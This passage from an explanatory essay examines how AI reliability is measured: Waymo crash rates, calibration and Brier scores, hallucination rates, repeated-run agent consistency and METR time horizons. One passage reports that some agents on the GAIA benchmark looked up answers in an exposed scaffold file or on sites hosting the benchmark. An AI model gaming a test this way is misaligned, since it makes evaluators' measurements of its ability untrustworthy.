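The last row gives the distance at which test driving would have an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is 20% better, if it is. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate reliability for deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. The human rate was also changing. It had been 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

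Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This comparison is now possible because the fleet has driven so many miles, and because an 82% difference takes far fewer miles to detect than a 20% difference.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes, which are rare. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure is based on the national death rate and applies only to a fleet with no deaths. By their formula, a fleet with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles to show that its rate is lower. The newer results also don't refute their argument about testing before release, because much of Waymo's mileage was driven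 after release, carrying paying passengers.

An outside study found a similar but smaller difference. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, so the average depends on the share of miles driven in each city.

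IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies, because they don't publish their driverless mileage. It counted 10 such crashes for Zoox, which could mean a higher or lower rate than Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data but cannot measure how often crashes happen.

### From robustness to reliability

Authors often present robustness scores as a reason to expect reliability. Written out in full, the argument is:

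1. Around each tested input, the classifier gives the right answer on nearly all similar inputs.
2. The tested neighbourhoods contain nearly all the inputs that occur in use.
3. The team knows how often each neighbourhood occurs in use.
4. These frequencies will stay the same.
5. Therefore, the classifier will rarely fail in use.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but a robustness score supports at most the first premise, and only if it counts correct answers, as robust accuracy does. The argument also requires the right answer to be the same throughout a neighbourhood. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence from image datasets that this is usually true, since the safe distance was 3 to 7 times the commonly used perturbation sizes. But that distance was calculated from a finite dataset, and adding examples can reduce it but not increase it. In their own artificial examples, the distance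 for the denser dataset was less than half that for the sparser one. There may be no safe distance for a condition as gradual as pneumonia.

The share of use covered by testing limits how low a failure rate can be claimed. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the most frequent cells until the tested cells account for, say, 99% of use, and cautiously treating the classifier as always wrong in the rest. With that rule, the estimated failure rate can't fall below 1%, however good the classifier is. A claim of one failure in 100,000 would require tested cells covering at least 99.999% of use.

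Knowledge of the profile is usually the weakest part of the argument. Training sets are a poor guide to it, because researchers often collect similar numbers of examples from each category. If the hospital knew nothing about the profile, it could say only that the X-ray classifier's failure rate lies between 20% and 38%, the rates in its best and worst cells.

A small mistake about how often rare inputs occur can make an estimate of a very low failure rate badly wrong. Suppose a classifier fails on one in a million ordinary images and on 10% of images showing an unusual implant. If one image in 10,000 shows the implant, the overall rate is about 1.1 failures per 100,000 images. If the true share is one in 1,000, the rate is about 10.1 per 100,000, about nine times as high. A hospital that checked 1,000 old images could easily miss the difference, since it would expect to find at most one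 image with the implant. A larger set of images would help, and would be fairly easy to collect because the images don't need labels.

Even an accurate profile can go out of date. A hospital may buy more portable machines, or doctors who trust the classifier may start sending it milder cases. If an attacker alters images to cause errors, the old frequencies no longer apply, because the attacker chooses the inputs. Waymo's record has the same problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless mileage at 170.7 million by the end of 2025, so roughly a third of the total to June 2026 came from the last six months of that period. The company pools results from successive versions of its software. Its comparisons also cover city streets with little or no snow, so a low crash rate there is weak evidence about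 how its cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

Zhao and colleagues propose updating the profile during use and adding software that detects sudden changes. This works best if the vendor publishes the error rate for each cell. The emergency department could then weight the rates in the table above by its own share of images in each cell and get an overall error rate of 30%, whereas a single figure of 22.8% from the vendor would be misleading. The department would have to run new tests for images from a new type of scanner that fit none of the cells.

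## Reliability as confidence that matches correctness

A failure rate describes a classifier's answers as a group, so a doctor can't use it to judge whether the answer for one X-ray is more likely to be wrong than the answer for another. Most classifiers also produce a confidence with each answer. They usually convert their scores for the categories into probabilities that add up to 100% and use the highest as the confidence. Many papers call a model reliable if its confidence is a good guide to whether the answer is right.

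A model's confidence can be a good guide to correctness in two ways, and a model can have one without the other. Calibration means that the stated confidence matches the observed rate of being right, so 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose models A and B each classify the same 1,000 X-rays and get 700 right. A assigns a confidence of 0.70 to every answer. B assigns 0.95 when it is right and 0.55 when it is wrong. Both get 30% of the X-rays wrong, so they are equally reliable by the measure in the previous section.

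A reliability diagram shows how well a model is calibrated. The researcher sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6, and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. A has a single point, which is on the diagonal. B has one point slightly above the diagonal, where the confidence is 0.95 and every answer is right, and another far below it, where the confidence is 0.55 and every answer is wrong.

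The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|

For A this is 0. For B it is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.20.

The Brier score uses no bins. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and B scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.55² = 0.0925. Overstating confidence worsens the expected score. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 0.7 and 0.25 for 0.9.

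The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. There are 700 × 300 = 210,000 such pairs. B's AUROC is 1 because the right answer has the higher confidence in every pair. All of A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random confidences would get.

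| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | Equal |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.20 | A |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.0925 | B |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | B |

The developers of either model could therefore report that theirs is more reliable. The Brier score doesn't show which one is, because it combines calibration and discrimination. It equals a calibration part, minus a discrimination part, plus a part that depends only on accuracy. For A that is 0 − 0 + 0.21, and for B it is 0.0925 − 0.21 + 0.21. In weather forecasting, where the Brier score and the reliability diagram come from, "reliability" means the calibration part, so A is more reliable by that definition.

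Most hospitals should still prefer B. Its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, so once someone has checked enough of its answers, the hospital can easily repair its calibration by reading 0.95 as "right" and 0.55 as "wrong". Relabelling can't help A, because its confidence carries no information about the individual patient. A's calibration error of zero also may not hold at another hospital. If A is right only 62% of the time there but still states 0.70, the error rises to 0.08.

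A is better for predicting the total number of errors. Its confidence implies 300 errors in 1,000 X-rays, which is correct. B's average confidence is 0.83, which implies only 170, so a manager who relied on that figure would hire too few radiologists for rechecking.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A model whose confidence was 0.951 when right and 0.950 when wrong would also score 1, even though the difference is too small for most doctors to notice.

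### How many bins

The calibration error of 0.20 for B requires bins narrow enough to separate 0.55 from 0.95. With a single bin, B's average confidence is 0.83 and its accuracy is 0.70, so the calibration error drops to 0.13. Wide bins can hide miscalibration completely. Suppose model C assigns a confidence of 0.6 to 500 cases and gets 80% of them right, and assigns 0.8 to another 500 and gets 60% right. C is less accurate when its confidence is higher, but with a single bin its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the calibration error is 0. With bins 0.1 wide, the error is 0.20.

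Narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because each contains few cases and its share of right answers varies by chance. For example, 1,000 cases from a perfectly calibrated model, with confidences spread between 0.65 and 0.75, could be divided into bins of equal size.

| Bins | Cases in each | Typical calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.42 |

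The true calibration error is 0 in every row. A reported error of 0.04 on 1,000 cases may therefore be only noise, and results from papers with different bins or test set sizes can't be compared directly. Careful papers report the number of bins and the calibration error that a perfectly calibrated model would typically get with them.

### Declining to answer

A hospital can use a model's confidence to decide which X-rays to send to a radiologist. Researchers call this selective prediction. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold falls.

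B's risk is 0 up to 70% coverage. Above that, the hospital has to accept some wrong answers, and the risk rises to 12.5% at 80% coverage and 30% at full coverage. A's curve is flat because all its answers have the same confidence. The hospital can only withhold some at random, so about 30% of the rest will be wrong however many it withholds.

Real models fall between these extremes. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) tested a model on 1,000 brain scans and withheld an answer if its confidence was below 0.6 or if the probabilities were spread too evenly over the categories. The model was wrong on 34 scans. This rule withheld 18 answers, 12 of them wrong, which left 22 errors among the other 982 and lowered the risk from 3.40% to 2.24%. Withholding 18 answers at random would have left the risk at about 3.4%, while a perfect rule would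 have withheld 18 errors and lowered it to 1.6%.

That is a good result for 18 extra readings, although almost two-thirds of the errors still reached the doctor without a warning. It is much weaker evidence about the model's confidence in general. Alshamlan no longer had the probabilities for each scan, so the calibration error and the full curve could not be calculated, and the AUROC could have been anywhere from 0.351 to 0.996. At the bottom of that range, the confidence would be a worse guide to correctness than a coin toss over most of the scans, even though the rule worked at its one threshold. It is also unclear which scans the thresholds were chosen on, so the rule might do worse on new ones.

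Alshamlan objects that medical imaging papers often report a model's accuracy after withholding doubtful cases without reporting its coverage, the share of cases it answers. An accuracy of 99% means little to a hospital if the model answers for only one patient in ten. Calibration also matters. A hospital that accepts only answers with a confidence above 0.9 might expect fewer than 10% of them to be wrong, but Alshamlan cites a finding by Guo and others that modern networks are systematically overconfident. The hospital should therefore set the threshold using observed errors rather than the model's stated confidence.

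### A wider definition

Tran and colleagues' *Plex* (2022) divides reliability into handling uncertainty, robust generalization, and adaptation. Handling uncertainty includes calibration and selective prediction. Robust generalization covers accuracy on data unlike the training data, and adaptation covers learning a new task from a few examples. The team measured the three areas with 10 types of tasks on 40 datasets of images and text. They also built a dataset for cases where the right label is uncertain, since a model that is 99% sure about an image on which people disagree is probably too sure.

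The combination is sensible because a model in use will meet unfamiliar inputs, and its users would like it to get them right, or else to signal doubt and then learn quickly from corrections. But the definition is much broader than the ordinary meaning of reliability, which doesn't include how quickly something learns a new job. It also makes robustness a part of reliability, while the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* makes reliability a part of robustness, so a reader who meets both papers can't use either word to define the other. The results for the separate areas are more informative than the label. *Plex* introduced models that set new records on many of the 40 datasets, but a hospital that never retrains its classifier wouldn't benefit from a gain in adaptation.

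### Getting a confidence out of a language model

A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, so its probabilities apply to particular wordings rather than to the answer they express. If a model divides its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", each phrase can have a low probability even though the two together have a high one. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each answer is a single letter, and researchers can use that letter's probability as the model's confidence. For open questions, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is right, and use the probability of "yes". Both methods require access to the probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their best models.

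Another method uses only the model's text output. The researcher asks the question ten times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and takes the share in the largest group as the confidence. If seven answers name Canberra, the confidence is 0.7. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and a model that has learned a popular mistake will repeat it every time and receive a confidence of 1.

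The easiest way to get a language model's confidence is to ask for a number. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, describes the official prompt for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions. The prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. Stated numbers tend to be round ones such as 90% or 95%, so most of the bins in a reliability diagram may be empty. The numbers can also change with the wording of the request. A language model's calibration error therefore depends partly on how its confidence is elicited, and a model that is well calibrated by one method may be badly calibrated by another. Researchers who test agents ask for confidence in a whole task and call the resulting score predictability.

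### The hallucination rate

A model can also express doubt without a number, by saying that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests whether models do so. It consists of 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which the models answer without tools such as web search. Another language model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

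incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at "high", its highest setting.

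Astra's 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it does not answer correctly, not among all questions. If its accuracy were 70%, it would answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and guess wrong on 59% of the other 300. That is 177 wrong answers, or about 18% of all questions. Its actual accuracy is between the 58% of Gemini 4 Carbon and the 79% of Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model, so it answers between 12% and 25% of all questions wrong.

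The same arithmetic works for other models. Fable's rate, for example, follows from its net score of 67, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

| Model and effort | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, as a share of correct and incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
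| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum, if 70% accurate | 70% | 18% | 12% | 59% | 20% |

If partial answers are rare, the last column is close to selective risk, and each model's result is one point on a risk–coverage curve. Argon answers about half the questions with a risk of 4%, and Fable answers about nine-tenths with a risk of 13%. These points don't show which model's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. To compare them, we would need Fable's risk if it answered only the half of the questions where its confidence was highest.

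The choice between Fable and Argon depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, each wrong answer cancels one right answer, and Fable is far ahead, with 67 to Argon's 46. Fable gives about 31 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones than Argon per 100 questions. Argon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. That could easily be true for drug doses, but probably not for a pub quiz.

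*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the original paper on the test, uses "reliability" for a low hallucination rate, so a model can count as reliable even if most of its answers are wrong. The paper places Claude 4.5 Haiku among the models with lower knowledge and higher reliability because its accuracy was 16% and its hallucination rate only 26%. That rate is the share of the remaining 84% of questions that Haiku answered wrongly, which comes to 22% of all questions. Leaving partial answers aside, about 58% of its attempts were wrong. For GPT-5 at high effort, with an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, the figure was about 56%. A user who relied on whatever answers came back would have done no better with Haiku, although Haiku was much more likely to decline to answer when it didn't know.

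The rate doesn't measure guessing perfectly either. A lucky guess counts as correct, so it drops out of the formula. A vague answer graded "partial" lowers the rate because it adds only to the denominator.

A model's measured hallucination rate also depends on the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a rate of 15% on the older version of the test in September, compared with 4% on the new version a month later. The rate for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, fell only from 51% to 50%. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, added others and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across the two versions. Faulty questions may explain part of Argon's fall, because when a model rarely gives a wrong answer, a handful of mistakes in the answer key can make up a large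 share of its recorded errors.

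## Reliability as the same result on repeated runs

A confidence score describes one attempt at a task, but an agent may handle the same request differently the next time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund in three of five identical runs and refuses it in the other two. A test that runs each task once can't reveal this. Researchers therefore repeat each task, and many call an agent reliable if it gets the same result every time.

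### Three ways to score repeated runs

Let p be the probability that an agent succeeds on a given task, and assume the runs are independent. Three measures are common, each averaged over the tasks in a benchmark.

| Measure | Meaning | Value for one task |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k | At least one of k runs succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)^k |
| pass^k | All k runs succeed | p^k |
| Outcome consistency | The runs end the same way | (2p − 1)² |

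Suppose agent X succeeds half the time on every task, while agent Y always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 97% | 50% |
| pass^5 | 3% | 50% |
| Outcome consistency | 0 | 1 |

X is more useful to a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works. Y is more useful to an airline that lets the agent act without supervision, as long as the airline knows which requests Y can't handle and sends those to a person.

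Real agents fall somewhere between the two. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it solved the last third half the time, its average would also be 50%, with a pass@5 of 66%, a pass^5 of 34% and an outcome consistency of 0.67.

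An outcome consistency score of C means that two runs of the same task end the same way with probability (1 + C)/2. Two runs agree 90% of the time at a score of 0.8 and 50% of the time at a score of 0, which is how often two fair coin tosses match.

The value of pass^k depends heavily on k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of 59%, a pass^8 of 43% and a pass^20 of 12%. Because the choice of k can make the same agent look reliable or unreliable, a pass^k figure is best read next to the average success rate.

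### An agent that always fails

An agent that fails every task every time has an outcome consistency of 1 because its results never vary, but few people would call such an agent reliable. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where Rabanser and colleagues publish their scores, includes a milder case. The least accurate of their 15 agents succeeds on only 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80.

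A very weak agent gets a fairly high outcome consistency score even if its few successes are scattered at random, because the score can't be below (2a − 1)², where a is the agent's average success rate. This minimum is 0.44 for an agent that succeeds 16.7% of the time, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as reproducible success and measures it with pass^k, so an agent that always fails scores 0. It also sorts tasks into those an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. It compares two versions of an agent task by task, because the average can stay the same when an agent improves on some tasks and gets worse on others.

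Pass^k does not separate consistency from ability. A pass^5 of 50% could come from agent Y, which never varies, or from an agent that succeeds 87% of the time on every task. Outcome consistency equals 4 × pass^2 − 4 × (average success rate) + 1, so readers can separate the two if a paper reports both pass^2 and the average success rate.

### Estimates from a few runs

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. For a task with c successes in n runs, *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the usual formula:

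pass^k = (number of ways to choose k of the c successes) / (number of ways to choose k of the n runs)

If 8 of 10 runs succeed, there are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten, and only one contains no failure. The estimated pass^8 is therefore 1/45, or 2.2%. The estimated pass@8 is 100%, because any eight of the ten runs include at least six successes.

*AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% too literally, as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 17%. The formula gives 2.2% after eight successes in ten runs, 20% after nine and 100% after ten, and these estimates average 17% over many repetitions of the test. The formula therefore works well for a benchmark with many tasks, but its result for a single task is very noisy.

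Outcome consistency has a different problem, since its usual estimate is too high on average. With five runs, agent X gets two or three successes on most tasks, for a score of 0.04. But on one task in 16 all five runs agree by chance, for a score of 1. Its average is 0.2, although its true consistency is 0. In general, with K runs,

average estimate = C + (1 − C)/K

For five runs, subtracting 0.2 from the score and dividing the result by 0.8 removes the bias. A reported 0.70 becomes about 0.63. The same 0.70 from 20 runs would become 0.68, so reported scores from studies with different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable.

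The formula in the preprint by Rabanser and colleagues had a more serious fault. It gave a task a score of 0 unless all five runs succeeded or all five failed, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the final version uses the formula above. Outcome-consistency scores quoted from the preprint are therefore on a different scale from those in the final version.

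### Earlier answers

Variation between repeated runs was a concern in reinforcement learning before language-model agents existed. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and two training runs that differ only in their random numbers can produce one good program and one useless one. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed measuring both the spread of the results and the risk of very bad ones. They measured spread with the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results, and risk with the average of the worst few per cent.

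For example, ten training runs might end with scores of 20, 70, 70, 74, 75, 75, 76, 80, 80 and 81. The middle half of the scores lies between 70 and 80, so the interquartile range is 10, which seems steady, but the average of the worst tenth is 20. That bad run matters to someone who can train only once, though it may not matter to someone who can train ten times and keep the best program.

Chan and colleagues applied these ideas over time within one training run, between training runs, and between repeated uses of a finished program. Tests of agents cover only the last, because the model's weights are already fixed. The measures suit tasks with a numerical score better than tasks an agent either passes or fails.

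Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) defined reliability by what users can anticipate. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*, they examined whether a model's errors fall on the questions that people find hard, whether it declines to answer when it would be wrong, and whether its answers stay right when the prompt changes. Larger and more heavily tuned models were more accurate overall, but they still made mistakes on easy questions, and they more often gave a wrong answer where earlier models had avoided answering.

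By this definition, agent Y's perfect consistency is not enough to make it reliable. If Y fails on the half of the tasks that people consider difficult, users can learn when to check its work. But if it also fails on simple requests, there is no range of tasks where users can safely skip checking, even though Y fails on the same tasks every time. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested are now several generations old, so their results are more dated than their definition.

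### Four dimensions and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues combine most of these ideas. They reviewed how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing handle reliability, and used those practices to define four dimensions with twelve measures.

| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs match? | Outcomes, frequency of actions, order of actions, resources used |
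| Robustness | Does accuracy hold up when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does stated confidence indicate success? | Calibration, AUROC, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, harm severity |

The two measures of actions, frequency and order, can give very different scores. In one run, an agent might look up a booking, check the refund policy and issue a refund. In another, it might check the policy before looking up the booking. Both runs have the same action frequencies, so the frequency score is 1. The order measure counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other, and divides that number by the length of the longer sequence. Here the result is 2/3, so the order score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A company that has to audit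 its agent may care about the difference in order, while most customers would not.

Resource consistency depends on how much cost, time and similar quantities vary between successful runs. The measure divides each quantity's standard deviation by its mean, averages these ratios and converts the average to a score from 0 to 1. If cost were the only quantity and two successful runs cost $1 and $3, the ratio would be 0.5 and the score would be e^−0.5, or about 0.61.

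Each robustness score is the accuracy under changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 20% to 18%.

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability is included only as 1 minus the Brier score, so calibration and AUROC have no separate weight.

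### How the agents were tested

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA, the larger of its two benchmarks, has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. In τ-bench, the other benchmark, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and passes if the booking database ends up in the right state. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

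Each agent attempted every task five times. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next piece of text, and the team set it to zero where possible. Outputs still varied because of small rounding differences and changes in server load. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o reworded each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, the team changed the format of dates and field names, or made tools fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

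The fault test was probably milder than its nominal fault rate suggests. The software triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it then automatically retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would see a fault on about 2% of its calls. An agent that made ten calls per task would encounter a fault in roughly one task in five.

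### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Low, with no dependable improvement across both benchmarks |
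| Actions | Similar types of action in each run, but in varying order |
| Resources | Large differences between runs, especially on GAIA |
| Tool faults and data formats | Near the maximum for most models |
| Reworded instructions | Large differences between models, with modest gains in the newest |
| Calibration | Clearly better in recent models |
| Discrimination | Generally better on τ-bench, but flat or worse on GAIA |
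| Rule-breaking | Much rarer in recent models |

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with broken tools but have trouble with reworded requests. Part of the contrast may arise because the fault test was mild. The effect of rewording also depends on the task. On τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid actions, whereas on GAIA a small misunderstanding can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake.

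Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, though the gap in reliability was smaller than the gap in accuracy.

Whether outcome consistency is "low" depends on how the agent is used. The four most accurate agents on the tracker score between 0.81 and 0.87. Corrected for five runs, these scores mean that two attempts at the same task end the same way about nine times in ten. That may be good enough for a research assistant whose work someone checks, but at an airline, about one customer in ten would have had a different outcome on another try.

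The headline comparison between reliability and accuracy also depends on the scale. Every agent scores between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness, so robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, has little room to rise. From the lowest-ranked agent to the highest, reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.87 and accuracy from 16.7% to 74.6%. The rise in reliability is much smaller in absolute terms, but it closes 58% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 70% for accuracy. About three-quarters of the rise in reliability comes from the Brier score. The flat results on particular measures, such as discrimination on GAIA, are stronger evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy than the slope of the total score is.

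### Robustness inside the total, safety outside it

Like *Plex*, Rabanser and colleagues count robustness as part of reliability. They do so because safety-critical industries expect a reliable system to keep working when conditions change. This fits the IEC's definition if the changes are part of normal use, as typos and rewordings are for a customer-service agent.

An engineer would then normally include such requests in proportion to how often they occur, and report one failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents have no fixed operational profile, because they may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. They add that people don't yet agree on what counts as a failure, since an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way. They therefore offer their measures as a provisional way to quantify reliability and don't claim to redefine it. Their reply is convincing for a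 general assistant, but less so for an agent serving an airline that has records of what its customers ask.

Averaging robustness with the other dimensions can also hide a weakness. One agent on the tracker has the lowest outcome consistency, at 0.55, and the highest robustness, at 0.99. It succeeds on only 50.3% of tasks, and that rate barely drops when conditions change. Its overall reliability is 0.80, in the middle of the ranking.

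Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averages can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% could still have an excellent average. They instead treat safety as a constraint that an agent must meet separately, and score it by how often the agent breaks rules and how severe the violations are. This is a sound decision, but it means that a high "overall reliability" score does not reflect safety, which is one of their four dimensions of reliability.

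*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses many of the same measures but keeps them all separate, and calls for setting a minimum acceptable result for each before the runs begin. This seems better for a buyer, because high robustness then can't make up for poor consistency. A single combined score is mainly useful for showing trends across many models.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that current agents are far from the 100% accuracy that would make them perfectly consistent, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Both claims were true of the agents they tested. The claims answer the objection that agents will become reliable without separate effort once they are capable enough. That objection is stronger at high accuracy, since an agent with 95% accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.81.

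They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be nearly useless, so they suggest that users drop or reweight measures that don't suit the task.

Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for claims about agents in general. With only 26 airline tasks, an agent's measured accuracy could easily be 15 points away from its accuracy on a larger set of similar tasks, no matter how many times the team repeated each task. The team also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and a different scaffold could change the results. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

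Another problem with GAIA was that some agents could look up the correct answers, either in a file that the scaffold left accessible or on websites that host the benchmark. An agent that did this every time would appear both accurate and consistent. The team fixed the problem for the final version. The study also predates newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so its scores don't describe the best agents now available.

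### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizon combines task difficulty with a required success rate. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs an agent on all the tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

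The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) states the formula as

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. For 80%, the bracket is 1/4, so a shallow curve with a small β gives a much shorter horizon than a steep one.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Someone who needs success four times out of five must choose tasks less than a fifth as long as someone who accepts 50%. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the horizon would be about 9 minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

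Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over 1 hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In May 2026, METR was already warning that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

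These figures are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is this wide because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The figures also depend on the shape of the fitted curve, which was shallower for Opus 4.6 because it occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR counted all the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9.

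The human times are uncertain too, but the trend in horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, while the time new models' horizons take to double changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Equal ratios between horizons don't represent equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An 80% horizon of 25 minutes is near the top of that 2-to-30-minute range, so a small change in an agent's ability could change its horizon a lot.

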